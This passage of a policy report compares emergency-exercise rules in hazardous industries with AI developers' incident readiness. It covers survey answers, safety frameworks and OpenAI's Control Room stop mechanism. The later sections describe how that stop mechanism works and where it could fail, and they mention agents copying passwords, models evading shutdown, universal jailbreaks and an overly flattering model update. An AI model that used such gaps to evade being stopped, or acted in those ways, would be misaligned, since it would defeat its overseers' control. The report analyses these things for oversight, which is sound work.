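The best interval in this example is √(2 × 2 ÷ 0.00001), or about 632 hours (26 days), which is close to monthly testing. The result depends on the invented numbers, and a generator that can still respond during its test loses less time, but very frequent testing can do more harm than good.

A power loss at the Vogtle plant in Georgia on March 20, 1990, shows why the time backup equipment spends out of service matters. One reactor was shut down for refueling, and one of its two backup generators was out for maintenance. A truck then hit a support in the electrical yard and cut off the outside power. The other generator started but soon stopped, and staff needed 36 minutes to restore power.

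### Wear and shared causes

Tests also wear out the equipment. In the early 1980s, plants had to test a generator every three days instead of every month if it had failed four or more of its last 100 tests. The schedule was meant to keep a close watch on unreliable generators, but many of the tests were fast starts from cold, which are hard on a large diesel engine. In 1984 the NRC encouraged plants to do fewer fast cold starts, and ten years later it let them drop the accelerated schedule. The λT/2 formula assumes that faults build up with time, so it leaves out faults caused by the strain of starting, even though each extra test adds another chance of one.

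Having two generators helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each has a 1% chance of failing when needed and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance of losing both is about 0.06%, roughly six times as high. Shared causes might include contaminated fuel, a design mistake, or a technician who makes the same wrong adjustment twice. Staff learn little about how often shared failures would happen from testing the generators one at a time.

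On July 25, 2006, a short circuit on the grid outside the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden caused a surge that shut down two of a reactor's four battery-backed power supplies. The two diesel generators that depended on them started but did not connect to the equipment they were supposed to power. Operators connected them by hand about 20 minutes later. All four supplies had the same design, so the surge could have disabled them all. A routine test of the diesel engines would not have reproduced the surge.

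Flooding is even harder to test for. The generators at Fukushima Daiichi could have passed a start test on the morning of the tsunami, because such a test does not show how high water can rise before it reaches the engine or its switchgear. Engineers have to study the flood hazard, and someone has to walk around the building looking for low doors and unsealed pipes. After Fukushima, the NRC required American plants to keep portable pumps and generators in case the installed equipment failed. A crew has to haul these into position and connect them, perhaps in the dark and through debris, so occasionally starting the engine tests only the easiest part of the job.

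## Which other hazardous industries must exercise their plans?

American and European laws require chemical plants, offshore oil companies, airports and hospitals to exercise their emergency plans, but the requirements vary. A US hospital must hold two exercises a year, while a US chemical plant may go ten years between field exercises, in which staff deploy with their equipment. Government officials start some offshore exercises without warning and grade the response.

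The table compares the main rules. Two of them cover many of the same chemical plants because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding community and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects the workers.

| Rule | What the operator must write | What it must exercise | How often | Who watches | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants: EPA, 40 CFR 68.96 | A response plan, if its own staff respond to releases | Notification; also tabletop and field exercises if its own staff respond | Notification yearly, tabletop every 3 years, field every 10 | The operator, and local responders if they choose to come | The operator must report what to fix and by when |
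| US chemical plants: OSHA, 29 CFR 1910.119(n) | An emergency action plan for the whole plant | Nothing | Never | Nobody | OSHA can cite a plant for a missing or inadequate plan |
| EU major-hazard sites: Seveso III, Article 12 | An internal plan; public authorities write an external one | Both plans, in a form the directive leaves open | At least every 3 years | Depends on the country | National penalties; authorities must stop operations if safety measures are seriously deficient |
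| US offshore oil: 30 CFR part 254 | An oil spill response plan | Notification, management team and equipment | Each part at least yearly, the whole plan every 3 years, plus surprise exercises | The company; officials run the surprise exercises | A repeat exercise or a notice of noncompliance |
| US airports: 14 CFR 139.325 | An airport emergency plan | A full-scale exercise, at airports with scheduled flights by larger airliners | Every 3 years | The airport; federal inspectors can check that it took place | No passing score; skipping the exercise puts the airport's certificate at risk |
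| US hospitals: 42 CFR 482.15 | An emergency plan | A full-scale exercise with the community, or a functional one if that is not available, plus one of the hospital's choice | Two exercises a year | The hospital; outside surveyors check its records later | The hospital must revise its plan as needed; serious violations can cost it Medicare payments |

### How the chemical exercise rule changed

Paragraph (n) of OSHA's 1992 process safety rule requires an emergency action plan and procedures for handling small releases, but a plant can comply without rehearsing either. The EPA's 1996 Risk Management Program covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals. These sites had to analyze a worst-case release and plan for emergencies, but for 20 years the EPA did not require them to hold exercises.

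The change came after a fire and explosion at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, in April 2013 killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety, and in 2016 the EPA proposed requiring a field exercise every five years and a tabletop exercise every year. The final rule, published a week before President Trump took office in January 2017, required a field exercise only every ten years and a tabletop exercise only every three, with a written report on each.

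The new provisions had compliance dates in 2021 or 2022, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), but the Trump administration rewrote the rule before then, in December 2019. The revised rule kept the exercises but removed the minimum frequency for field exercises, and it turned the required contents of the report into recommendations. The Biden administration restored both requirements in 2024.

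Under the current rule, all but the lowest-risk sites had to test their notification procedures by December 19, 2024, and must do so every year. Sites whose own staff respond to releases must hold their first tabletop exercise by December 21, 2026, according to North Carolina DEQ, the state's environmental regulator. Their first field exercise is due before March 15, 2027. The text quoted by Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, allows more than ten years between field exercises only if the local response agencies agree in writing that ten years is impractical. Under these deadlines, a plant could have held only notification exercises and still been in compliance nearly a decade after the EPA adopted the exercise requirement.

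Many sites will never have to do more than that. The EPA (2026) distinguishes responding facilities, whose employees tackle a release, from non-responding ones, which leave it to the public fire service. Only responding facilities need tabletop and field exercises. This makes some sense, since a small warehouse has no response team to exercise. But the firefighters who would deal with a release there may never have practiced at the site, and the EPA's rule doesn't require the site to invite them to do so.

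In February 2026 the EPA proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule. The summary of the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists exercises among the subjects of the proposed changes, but the detailed text would keep the exercise requirements. On exercises, the EPA asks only whether a plant should be able to record that it tried to involve local responders and failed. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, still described the package as a proposal on August 7, and the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists it at the proposal stage. Mondaq reported in January that the EPA expected to publish a final rule in late 2026. The December and March deadlines stand until it does.

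The EPA has already postponed a separate planning duty. Plants near navigable water that could cause substantial harm by spilling hazardous chemicals into it had to submit response plans by June 2027. In October 2026, the agency moved that deadline to June 2030, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026).

### What chemical exercises cost, and who turns up

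In 2017 the EPA estimated that field and tabletop exercises would cost about $25 million a year and notification exercises $1.4 million, together about a fifth of the roughly $131 million cost of its whole chemical rule. The 2026 proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly because plants would no longer have to study and adopt safer technology. The EPA counted no savings from exercises because it plans to keep them.

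The agency did not estimate how much harm exercises would prevent. In 2017 it put the damage from accidents at the regulated plants at about $275 million a year. The exercises would therefore pay for themselves if they reduced that damage by a little under 10%:

($25 million + $1.4 million) ÷ $275 million ≈ 9.6%

That target is hard to meet because most of the damage was to the plants' own property. An explosion can wreck a plant before anyone has time to respond, and an exercise can reduce only the harm that follows. But the total also leaves out some harm that is hard to price, such as the fear and disruption of an evacuation.

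The EPA justifies its wider rollback partly by a fall in reportable accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. This decline doesn't show whether exercises are useful, because it measures how often serious accidents happen rather than how well people respond to them, and the figures end before the first exercise deadline.

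Industry's more persuasive objection was that exercises would take up local responders' time. A field exercise works best with the local fire department, which may consist of volunteers and have several plants in its area. Companies worried that they would break the rule if responders refused to take part, and several commenters asked the EPA to accept a documented attempt to involve them. The agency replied that a plant could comply without the responders' participation. If local officials would not help plan an exercise, the plant could set its own schedule, within the rule's minimum requirements.

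A plant's owner can avoid a penalty by recording that local responders did not answer invitations to an exercise, but the exercise is weaker without them. Local emergency planning committees are supposed to bring plants, firefighters and officials together, but many may not be functioning. A 2023 EPA survey of the states counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236, roughly a third of the total, that were inactive or whose status was unknown. Where the committee is inactive, a plant's staff might hold a successful exercise and still not know whether the local fire engines carry the right foam for its chemicals.

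Plants can count exercises held under other federal, state or local rules if those exercises meet the same requirements, according to the text of section 68.96 reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. They can also count their response to a real release if they evaluate it.

### How an unannounced oil spill exercise works

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal offshore regulator, enforces rules that require offshore operators to exercise their whole spill plan every three years. Operators organize these exercises themselves, and BSEE also runs its own, which it calls government-initiated unannounced exercises. The Coast Guard runs similar unannounced exercises for ships and ports, and the EPA runs them for oil storage sites on land.

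The EPA's version is the easiest to follow. Anderson, Pasquerella and Swackhammer (2009), in *Government-Initiated Unannounced Exercises (GIUE) under the Facility Response Plan (FRP) rule*, explain how the agency's officials ran one at the time:

1. The officials choose a site. They favor those that have never had such an exercise, have failed one, or have not held any exercise in the past three years.
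2. They write a scenario from the site's own plan. It is a small spill, with no more than 2,100 gallons reaching the water.
3. They arrive without warning and ask for the qualified individual, the person whom the plan authorizes to start a response. If that person is on vacation, the exercise goes ahead with the alternate.
4. They start the clock. From that moment, staff must act as if someone has just discovered the spill and the oil is already in the water.
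5. Staff notify the authorities, call in the response team or its contractor, and deploy a floating barrier called a boom. The usual requirement is 1,000 feet of boom, or twice the length of the largest vessel that loads there if that is longer, with the means to deploy it within an hour of discovery.
6. The officials step in only for safety and end the exercise within four hours. The company pays its own costs, including those of its contractors.

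This design tests things an operator could otherwise arrange in advance, such as whether the alternate knows the job and whether the contractor's boat is free. The small spill keeps the cost down, but surrounding 2,100 gallons of oil does not show that a site could handle a burst tank.

The guidelines also capped surprise exercises at 10% of the sites in a region each year, so an average site would wait at least ten years for one. A site that passed could not face another for three years. Companies will accept surprise exercises more readily if passing one brings an exemption, but during the exemption a manager can be fairly sure that no inspector will start another.

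BSEE's exercises are larger. They start when BSEE tells a company official about an imaginary spill. The company must then alert the authorities, assemble its management team and show that it could get equipment moving. It may refuse only if taking part would be unsafe. Offshore's *BSEE conducts unannounced oil spill response exercise* (2022) describes an exercise in which Equinor's American subsidiary had to assemble its team in Houston on May 24, 2022, and deploy equipment on June 1. The managers could be surprised on the first day, but the equipment crews probably had a week to get ready.

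### What the surprise exercises found

BSEE ran 28 of these exercises in 2018 and 2019, of which 17 were functional and 11 were full-scale. Seven required the operator to deal with an undersea blowout. Some of the problems described in BSEE's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020) would have been hard to find by reading the plans. Some response team members let the first emergency call go to voicemail because they didn't recognize the number and assumed it was spam. In one deployment, the water was too shallow for the equipment listed in the plan. In another exercise, controllers simulated a power cut, and the operator could no longer use the underwater robot on board to work the valves that seal the well.

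Another finding was that the person in charge of an offshore facility could be overwhelmed with calls in the first phase of a response, as the police duty officer was in Manchester. BSEE recommended assigning someone to handle communication with that person. Evaluators also saw "over-coaching", which suggests advisers were supplying some of the answers.

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *BSEE Has Opportunities To Help Industry Improve Oil Spill Preparedness* (2018) shows that surprise exercises can also reveal weaknesses in the regulator's response. Auditors watched two exercises in the Gulf of Mexico in which companies called BSEE to report a simulated spill. In one, the calls went to voicemail and nobody responded for 30 minutes. In the other, nobody ever called back. BSEE said the delay would not affect a real response, because a company must act at once and the Coast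 Guard's National Response Center would alert the authorities. But the center did not answer the first calls immediately in either exercise.

The auditors also found that, of ten operators that had taken part in surprise exercises since 2014, five had no after-action report on file, and none of the files explained why BSEE had picked that operator. With about 80 operators in the Gulf and 17 exercises a year, BSEE tested each operator about once every five years on average. Some waited longer, because BSEE had no written strategy for choosing operators and sometimes had to retest companies that had done badly. BSEE said it had fixed the record-keeping and would formalize its planning.

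BSEE's power to punish a poor performance was also uncertain. It could suspend its approval of a spill plan, but this would essentially shut the facility down. For most faults it issued a notice of noncompliance instead. It issued 15 in fiscal year 2017, mainly for missing contractor agreements and outdated plans, but no statute expressly gave its spill division the authority to issue them. The inspector general thought this uncertainty could make it harder to get faults corrected.

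Even a surprise exercise usually involves no real oil. In the United States, researchers test recovery equipment in a large outdoor tank in New Jersey, which cannot reproduce days of wind and current. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General reported that a Norwegian spill-response association obtains permits each year to release 100 to 150 cubic meters of oil (629 to 944 barrels) in the North Sea and then practices recovering it. These releases cause some pollution, but they provide direct evidence about whether the equipment limits harm, which a nuclear exercise can't provide.

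### Frequency, independence and public results

Seveso III, the EU directive on major-hazard sites, is the only rule in the table that requires both site operators and outside authorities to test their emergency plans, at least every three years. The duty applies to the sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances. But Article 12 doesn't say what counts as a test, so one country could require a full-scale exercise while another accepted a tabletop discussion.

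American airports have a clearer duty, because the rule specifies a full-scale exercise. It sets no performance standard for that exercise, but a neighboring section, 14 CFR 139.319, sets one for fire crews. When a federal inspector asks for a demonstration, the first fire truck must reach the midpoint of the farthest runway used by airliners and begin spraying within three minutes of the alarm. The test covers only a tiny part of the response to a crash, but it is easy to repeat and has a clear pass-or-fail result.

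How often exercises are held matters most when they are rare. A chemical plant that holds a field exercise every ten years will have three results after 30 years. By the calculation used earlier for nuclear exercises, three passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. An airport would hold ten exercises in that time, and ten passes in a row would lower that limit to 26%. When the gaps are long, many people who learned from one exercise will also have left before the next.

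Exercises vary even more in who grades them and whether they come as a surprise. Chemical plants and hospitals evaluate themselves, and outsiders mostly check the paperwork later. Federal evaluators grade nuclear exercises, but the operator knows the date. Only the oil spill exercises have outside graders and come without warning, and running them that way requires staff. When the auditors visited in 2017, BSEE's spill division had filled 23 of its 31 positions.

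A legal duty to hold exercises doesn't guarantee that they take place, and without outside checks some operators don't hold them. The EPA's *Quality and Consistency Review of SPCC and FRP Plans* (2021) examined a sample of oil facilities inspected in 2018 and 2019, and found that numerous sites had not held required drills and exercises or had not trained their staff. The EPA warned that the sample did not represent all regulated sites, so the findings can't be used to estimate a national rate.

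Outsiders can learn very little about the results. BSEE published its lessons from the 28 exercises as general advice, without naming companies or giving a pass rate. *Oil Spill Response Exercises Exposed Serious Vulnerabilities*, by the watchdog group POGO, fairly criticized BSEE's report as vague. A Gulf Coast resident cannot tell from that report which company's equipment failed in shallow water. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with evaluators, but it also removes much of the public pressure to improve.

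The U.S. Coast Guard routinely reported to its parent department the number of exercises conducted and successfully completed, according to its *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018* (2017). It also set quotas of up to four exercises a year for local units. The quotas ensure that exercises happen, but a unit under pressure to meet one might choose easy scenarios, and the count of successes would not reveal this.

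The EPA collects even less information from chemical plants. Under the section of the rules reproduced in FindLaw's *Emergency response program and exercises*, each plant must give the agency the dates of its most recent notification, tabletop and field exercises, but it does not have to report how they went.

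## What have AI developers written down, and what do they say they have tested?

Chemical plants report the date of their last exercise to the EPA. For AI developers, the nearest public equivalent is a voluntary questionnaire. In 2025 and 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked developers which parts of an emergency response they had in place and whether they had tested them. Only Z.ai, a Beijing company, claimed everything on the list. OpenAI answered in general terms, Anthropic referred the institute to other documents, and Google DeepMind and Meta left the question blank.

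### Five boxes to tick

A company could tick any of these:

- **Rollback.** It can roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, and in the past 12 months it has successfully tested a full rollback, including for its own staff.
- **Throttling.** It can quickly tighten safeguards or restrict functions such as web browsing worldwide, and has tested this on the same terms.
- **Live drill.** It has held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past 12 months.
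- **Written plan.** It has a documented plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold that triggers the response, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week.
- **Government contacts.** It has a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at the relevant agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber attacks.

It could also tick "none of the above" or explain itself in a text field.

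Rollback and throttling mainly test equipment, while a live drill would test people. A company could have the written plan and the government contacts without having tried either. Some boxes combine several claims, so a company that had rolled back a model for its customers but not for its own researchers would have to leave the rollback box empty, as would a company that had never tried. The phrase "drill/simulation" covers both a functional exercise and a full-scale one. The institute did not ask how long a test took, who watched it or what went wrong.

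In the table, Zhipu AI and Z.ai are the same company, which changed its name in 2025.

| Year | Company | Rollback | Throttling | Live drill | Written plan | Government contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Zhipu AI | Ticked | Ticked | Not ticked | Ticked | Ticked |
| 2025 | xAI | Ticked | Ticked | Not ticked | Not ticked | Not ticked |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Own words: has the ability and has used it | Own words: has the ability | Not mentioned | Own words: formal plans, response leads, on-call staff | Not mentioned |
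| 2026 | Z.ai | Ticked | Ticked | Ticked | Ticked | Ticked |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Own words: has the ability and has used it | Own words: has the ability | Not mentioned | Own words: formal plans, response leads, on-call staff | Not mentioned |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Links only | Links only | Links only | Links only | Links only |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| 2026 | Meta | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

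The later answers appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July and based on evidence collected up to June 3. xAI did not return that year's survey, so its two ticks from 2025 are out of date by the question's 12-month standard. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which the institute also graded, did not return the survey either.

Google DeepMind and Meta answered other parts of the survey. Their blank cells don't show that they have no plan or have never held a drill, and neither company ticked "none of the above". A company's lawyers may prefer silence to a statement that a court could later hold against it. Outsiders can't tell from the blanks whether either company could withdraw a model overnight.

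### How much the answers prove

The companies reported their own answers and could tick a box without giving a date or a result. Z.ai (Zhipu) ticked five boxes without explanation. Those answers may be accurate. In 2025 it had left only the live-drill box empty, and if it took the question seriously, it might well have held its first drill the following year.

Z.ai's other answers are a reason for caution, though. In 2025, the company, also known as Zhipu, told the Future of Life Institute that it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. A year later, it said that it had not published one, and the institute's reviewers agreed. Perhaps its staff had misread the question in 2025 or counted a different document. Its answers about testing could also be wrong, and outsiders can't check those the way they can check whether a framework has been published.

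Z.ai also publishes the weights of many of its models, including GLM-4.6, so anyone can download and run them. A rollback on the company's own servers would not stop those copies, so Z.ai could have passed the test described in the survey and still be unable to withdraw a dangerous model. The reviewers credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but gave it a D- overall.

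OpenAI wrote several paragraphs but ticked none of the five boxes. In both years it said that it could quickly roll back models worldwide and restrict what they do, such as their use of tools. As evidence, it cited its withdrawal of an update that had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, too flattering. That was real use, the top rung of the ladder, but it took place in April 2025, more than 12 months before June 2026, and OpenAI offered no newer example. It also didn't say whether a rollback would take less than 12 hours or cover the models its own staff use.

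OpenAI's wording about its planning became slightly firmer. In 2025 it said it had formal incident plans for "key areas of operations" and was still working on protocols specific to AI safety. In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, it included those protocols among its formal plans. It described response leads and on-call rotations, which resemble the incident commander and duty roster in the survey, though a "response lead" may or may not have the authority to cut off paying customers. OpenAI did not mention a drill or a government contact in either answer.

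Anthropic gave links to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its Frontier Compliance Framework of February 2026 and its transparency website. Policies can show that a company has assigned roles and set thresholds, but the institute had asked for something more specific. Similarly, an inspector who asked an airport about its last full-scale exercise would learn nothing about the exercise from a copy of the airport's emergency plan.

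The government-contacts box also doesn't show whether a company must use the contacts it has. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute separately asked companies whether they had a written policy of notifying outside authorities when testing showed that a model exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk, even if they never released it. Zhipu said it would have to tell a regulator, while OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy. In its 2026 recommendations, the institute still urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

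### What the safety frameworks promise

The documents Anthropic linked to are usually called frontier safety frameworks, and most large developers now publish one. The developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping to design a biological weapon, and says how it will respond if a model gets close to having them. These frameworks overlap only partly with emergency plans, because they mostly govern decisions that executives can make over days or weeks with test results in front of them. An emergency plan has to work even if the people in charge are asleep while a model is already doing harm.

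Anthropic's policy has gone furthest in promising exercises. In the May 2025 version, the company promised to write procedures for three kinds of incident: reaching a capability threshold that required it to pause training, a security breach involving model weights, and a severe flaw in the safeguards of a deployed model. It also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) credited the policy with having institutionalized "incident readiness exercises", which could easily be read to mean that Anthropic had already held some. The policy only committed the company to holding them in the future, and it did not set a schedule or require Anthropic to publish the results.

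Anthropic has since replaced that version with version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute criticized the new version for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause and called on the company to reverse the change. A promise to hold exercises binds a company only while it remains in the current text, so outsiders who rely on such a promise have to check each new version.

OpenAI made a similar commitment earlier, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta published in December 2023. The framework called for safety drills at least once a year, so that staff could practice responding to fast-moving emergencies and rehearse how the company would hold up under commercial pressure. But OpenAI mentioned no such drill in either of its survey answers, even though the survey had a box for one.

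Google DeepMind's framework includes a response plan, but the term is narrower than it would be at a nuclear plant. The company draws one up when a model reaches an alert threshold, meaning that tests suggest it may be close to a dangerous capability. *all the labs ai safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the 2025 text as assigning approval of the plan to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils, joined by "and/or". This flexibility does little harm when there is a month to decide, but in an emergency staff could lose hours finding out which council had to meet. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of the company's top executives.

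In the same survey, Google DeepMind was the only company to describe its current framework, version 3.1, as fully implemented. It said it had put in place everything required by the policy "and the risks we have detected". That wording could leave the claim true even if safeguards for risks it has not yet detected exist only on paper. Anthropic and Meta each described their frameworks as substantially implemented. The survey asked companies that chose this answer to say which parts were missing and when they would be ready, but neither did. The missing parts might be trivial or include the emergency procedures.

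Meta and xAI have described stopping a model in plainer terms. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Its current document is the newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 lists steps the company might take if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, including calling law enforcement, cutting off the accounts involved and temporarily shutting the whole system down. This reads more like an emergency plan than most of what the other companies have published. However, the institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

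The next table sorts these statements by how much the companies claim to have done. A company that appears to have claimed nothing may still have done the work.

| Company | Promises, or describes as a possible step | Says it has | Says it has tested or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Procedures for three kinds of incident, and exercises (2025 policy) | A framework that is substantially implemented | Nothing stated in the survey |
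| OpenAI | Better playbooks; yearly drills (2023 framework) | Rollback, throttling, incident plans, on-call staff | One real rollback, in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | A response plan when a model nears a dangerous capability | A framework that is fully implemented for detected risks | Nothing stated in the survey |
| Meta | Stopping development of a model with a critical risk (2025 framework) | A framework that is substantially implemented | Nothing stated in the survey |
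| xAI | Temporary shutdown in an imminent catastrophe (2025 framework) | Nothing beyond the two tested capabilities | Rollback and throttling (2025 survey) |
| Z.ai | No published framework | A written plan, a duty roster, government contacts | Rollback, throttling and a live drill |

In the survey, none of the six companies described an outside check of its emergency response, so the table has no column for outside checks. Some did report outside tests of their models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, before it released GPT-5.5, government institutes in the United States and Britain had tested the model's ability to assist with cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The British institute also received prototype safeguards and unpublished details of how OpenAI's monitoring system works, to look for weaknesses. Two other organizations, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, tried to find "universal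 jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reported outside testing, while Z.ai said that it had commissioned none.

These tests are valuable, and they go deeper than anything local fire departments get to see at chemical plants. But they measure whether an attack gets through the safeguards. The outside testers were not asked to find out what would happen if one got through on a Sunday night, which would depend on who noticed, who decided what to do and how quickly the developer took the model offline.

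### Twelve frameworks, scored

A framework with vague triggers is hard to test, even if a company wants to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how definite the frameworks' promises are. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' management of AI risks. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a supporting quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

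Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
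| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

Governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, matters most for an emergency plan. It also has the widest gap between the median and the ceiling, at 55 percentage points. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without detailing it. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies could close these gaps without new science, since banks and airlines appointed risk officers and auditors long ago.

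The wording of the frameworks also makes them hard to test. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. If a framework allows executives to "consider" withdrawing a model when the risk is "severe", an exercise might present them with strong evidence that the model is helping criminals, and they might discuss it for a day and leave the model running. Even evaluators who thought this a terrible decision couldn't mark it as a failure, because the executives did consider withdrawal. A nuclear plant's crew, by contrast, has 15 minutes to declare an emergency, so evaluators can fail a crew that takes 20.

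The companies can reasonably argue that nobody has decades of accident data on frontier models from which to derive thresholds, and that a number chosen too early could force a shutdown over something harmless or, worse, permit something dangerous that falls just below it. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. This argument works better for the thresholds than for the rest of the plan, because a company can name the person who decides, and a deputy, even when it is unsure how dangerous a capability is.

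The researchers assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and mainly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company with an excellent emergency team but a short public document would score badly. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on the scoring study, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. The peer ceiling, which combines the best parts of 12 frameworks, is a strikingly low 54%, but no company has reached it, and it might be difficult to combine all its parts in one organization.

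Some frameworks had also become weaker when companies revised them. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company doesn't list or explain its changes. It is also hard, for the same reason, to track whether a promise to run exercises has changed between versions of a policy.

### OpenAI's stop mechanism for research

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Control Room*, which makes a much more specific claim than any in its survey answers. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which researchers run models, such as training, evaluation and data processing, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in the article *Stopped in 35 secs* in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports that OpenAI's services for customers run on separate infrastructure,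 which already had its own means of taking models down.

When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitoring system or a person stops the job, Control Room records it as terminated and the engine rejects further requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engine stores Control Room's recent answers in a cache and reuses them instead of checking every time. Raj reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

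Two features of the design make the system more likely to work in an emergency. The check takes place in the inference engine, which is fairly uniform across the company, and not in the code of each experiment, which researchers constantly change. The system also "fails closed", meaning that the engines refuse every request if Control Room itself breaks down. Such a failure would stop research across the company, so people would notice it within minutes, whereas a broken siren goes unnoticed until somebody tests it. This is a disruptive way to discover a fault, but it avoids the long hidden outages that surveillance tests are meant to find.

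It would not reveal every fault. If engineers forgot to connect a new inference engine to Control Room, jobs on that engine would run normally, and the mistake might go unnoticed until someone tried to stop one. *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, an article in the Indian technology publication CIOL, points out that the underlying research process may keep running after the model's output stops. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. If an agent, a model that acts through software with little supervision, has copied a password or started a program on somebody else's computer, the copied password and the program remain after the agent is cut off.

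The 35 seconds also start late. In the sum set out earlier for withdrawing a model, they cover only the switch itself. Suppose that a monitor raises an alarm two hours after an agent begins to misbehave, and a manager takes another hour to decide. The total is three hours and 35 seconds, of which the stop mechanism accounts for about 0.3%:

35 ÷ (3 × 3,600 + 35) ≈ 0.003

Making the mechanism instantaneous would hardly change that total. Letting an automatic monitor stop the job without waiting for a person would help far more. Control Room allows this, though such a monitor will sometimes stop harmless work. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not said how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those were false alarms, and has disclosed no independent measurements of the system under different conditions.

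OpenAI has therefore deployed a mechanism for stopping research jobs and stated a time limit for doing so, which goes well beyond promising to develop one. The only public evidence that it meets the limit is OpenAI's own statement. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that several companies were building such mechanisms, and that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Repeatedly stopping a cooperative job would show that the mechanism works, but not that it would work against a model that had found another way to get computing power.

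### Scenario talks among executives

In October 2026, a month before OpenAI announced Control Room, Axios reported that AI companies were also rehearsing for a catastrophe in another way. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) found that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what might follow a disaster caused by AI. They thought the disaster would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, electricity or water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

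However, these talks were mostly about politics. Curi describes planning for a public and political revolt, with most of the effort going into educating members of Congress. Companies want to influence the laws that politicians will seek after a first catastrophe. An oil company might learn something useful from an exercise about the congressional hearings that would follow a spill, but the exercise would not test whether its boats could reach the oil.

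An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, which it does not regard as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description matches a tabletop exercise, the second rung of the ladder, which can reveal gaps in a plan but not how quickly staff would find the faulty model or stop it. The spokesperson did not say how often the exercises take place, who takes part, or whether the teams change anything afterwards.

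The discussions are still worth having, since tabletops are a normal first step toward harder exercises. But if senior people at these companies really expect a serious incident within a year, they don't have the several years that federal doctrine allows for working up to those exercises.

### Why so little is public

Companies have given few reasons for keeping their plans private. The clearest came in response to a different question in the survey, which asked whether a company has a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most tasks, controllable and safe. In 2025 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not yet reached that level. The following year, as Z.ai, it said instead that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained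 about the solutions. Anthropic also said that its plan was internal and, when asked why, linked to its compliance framework.

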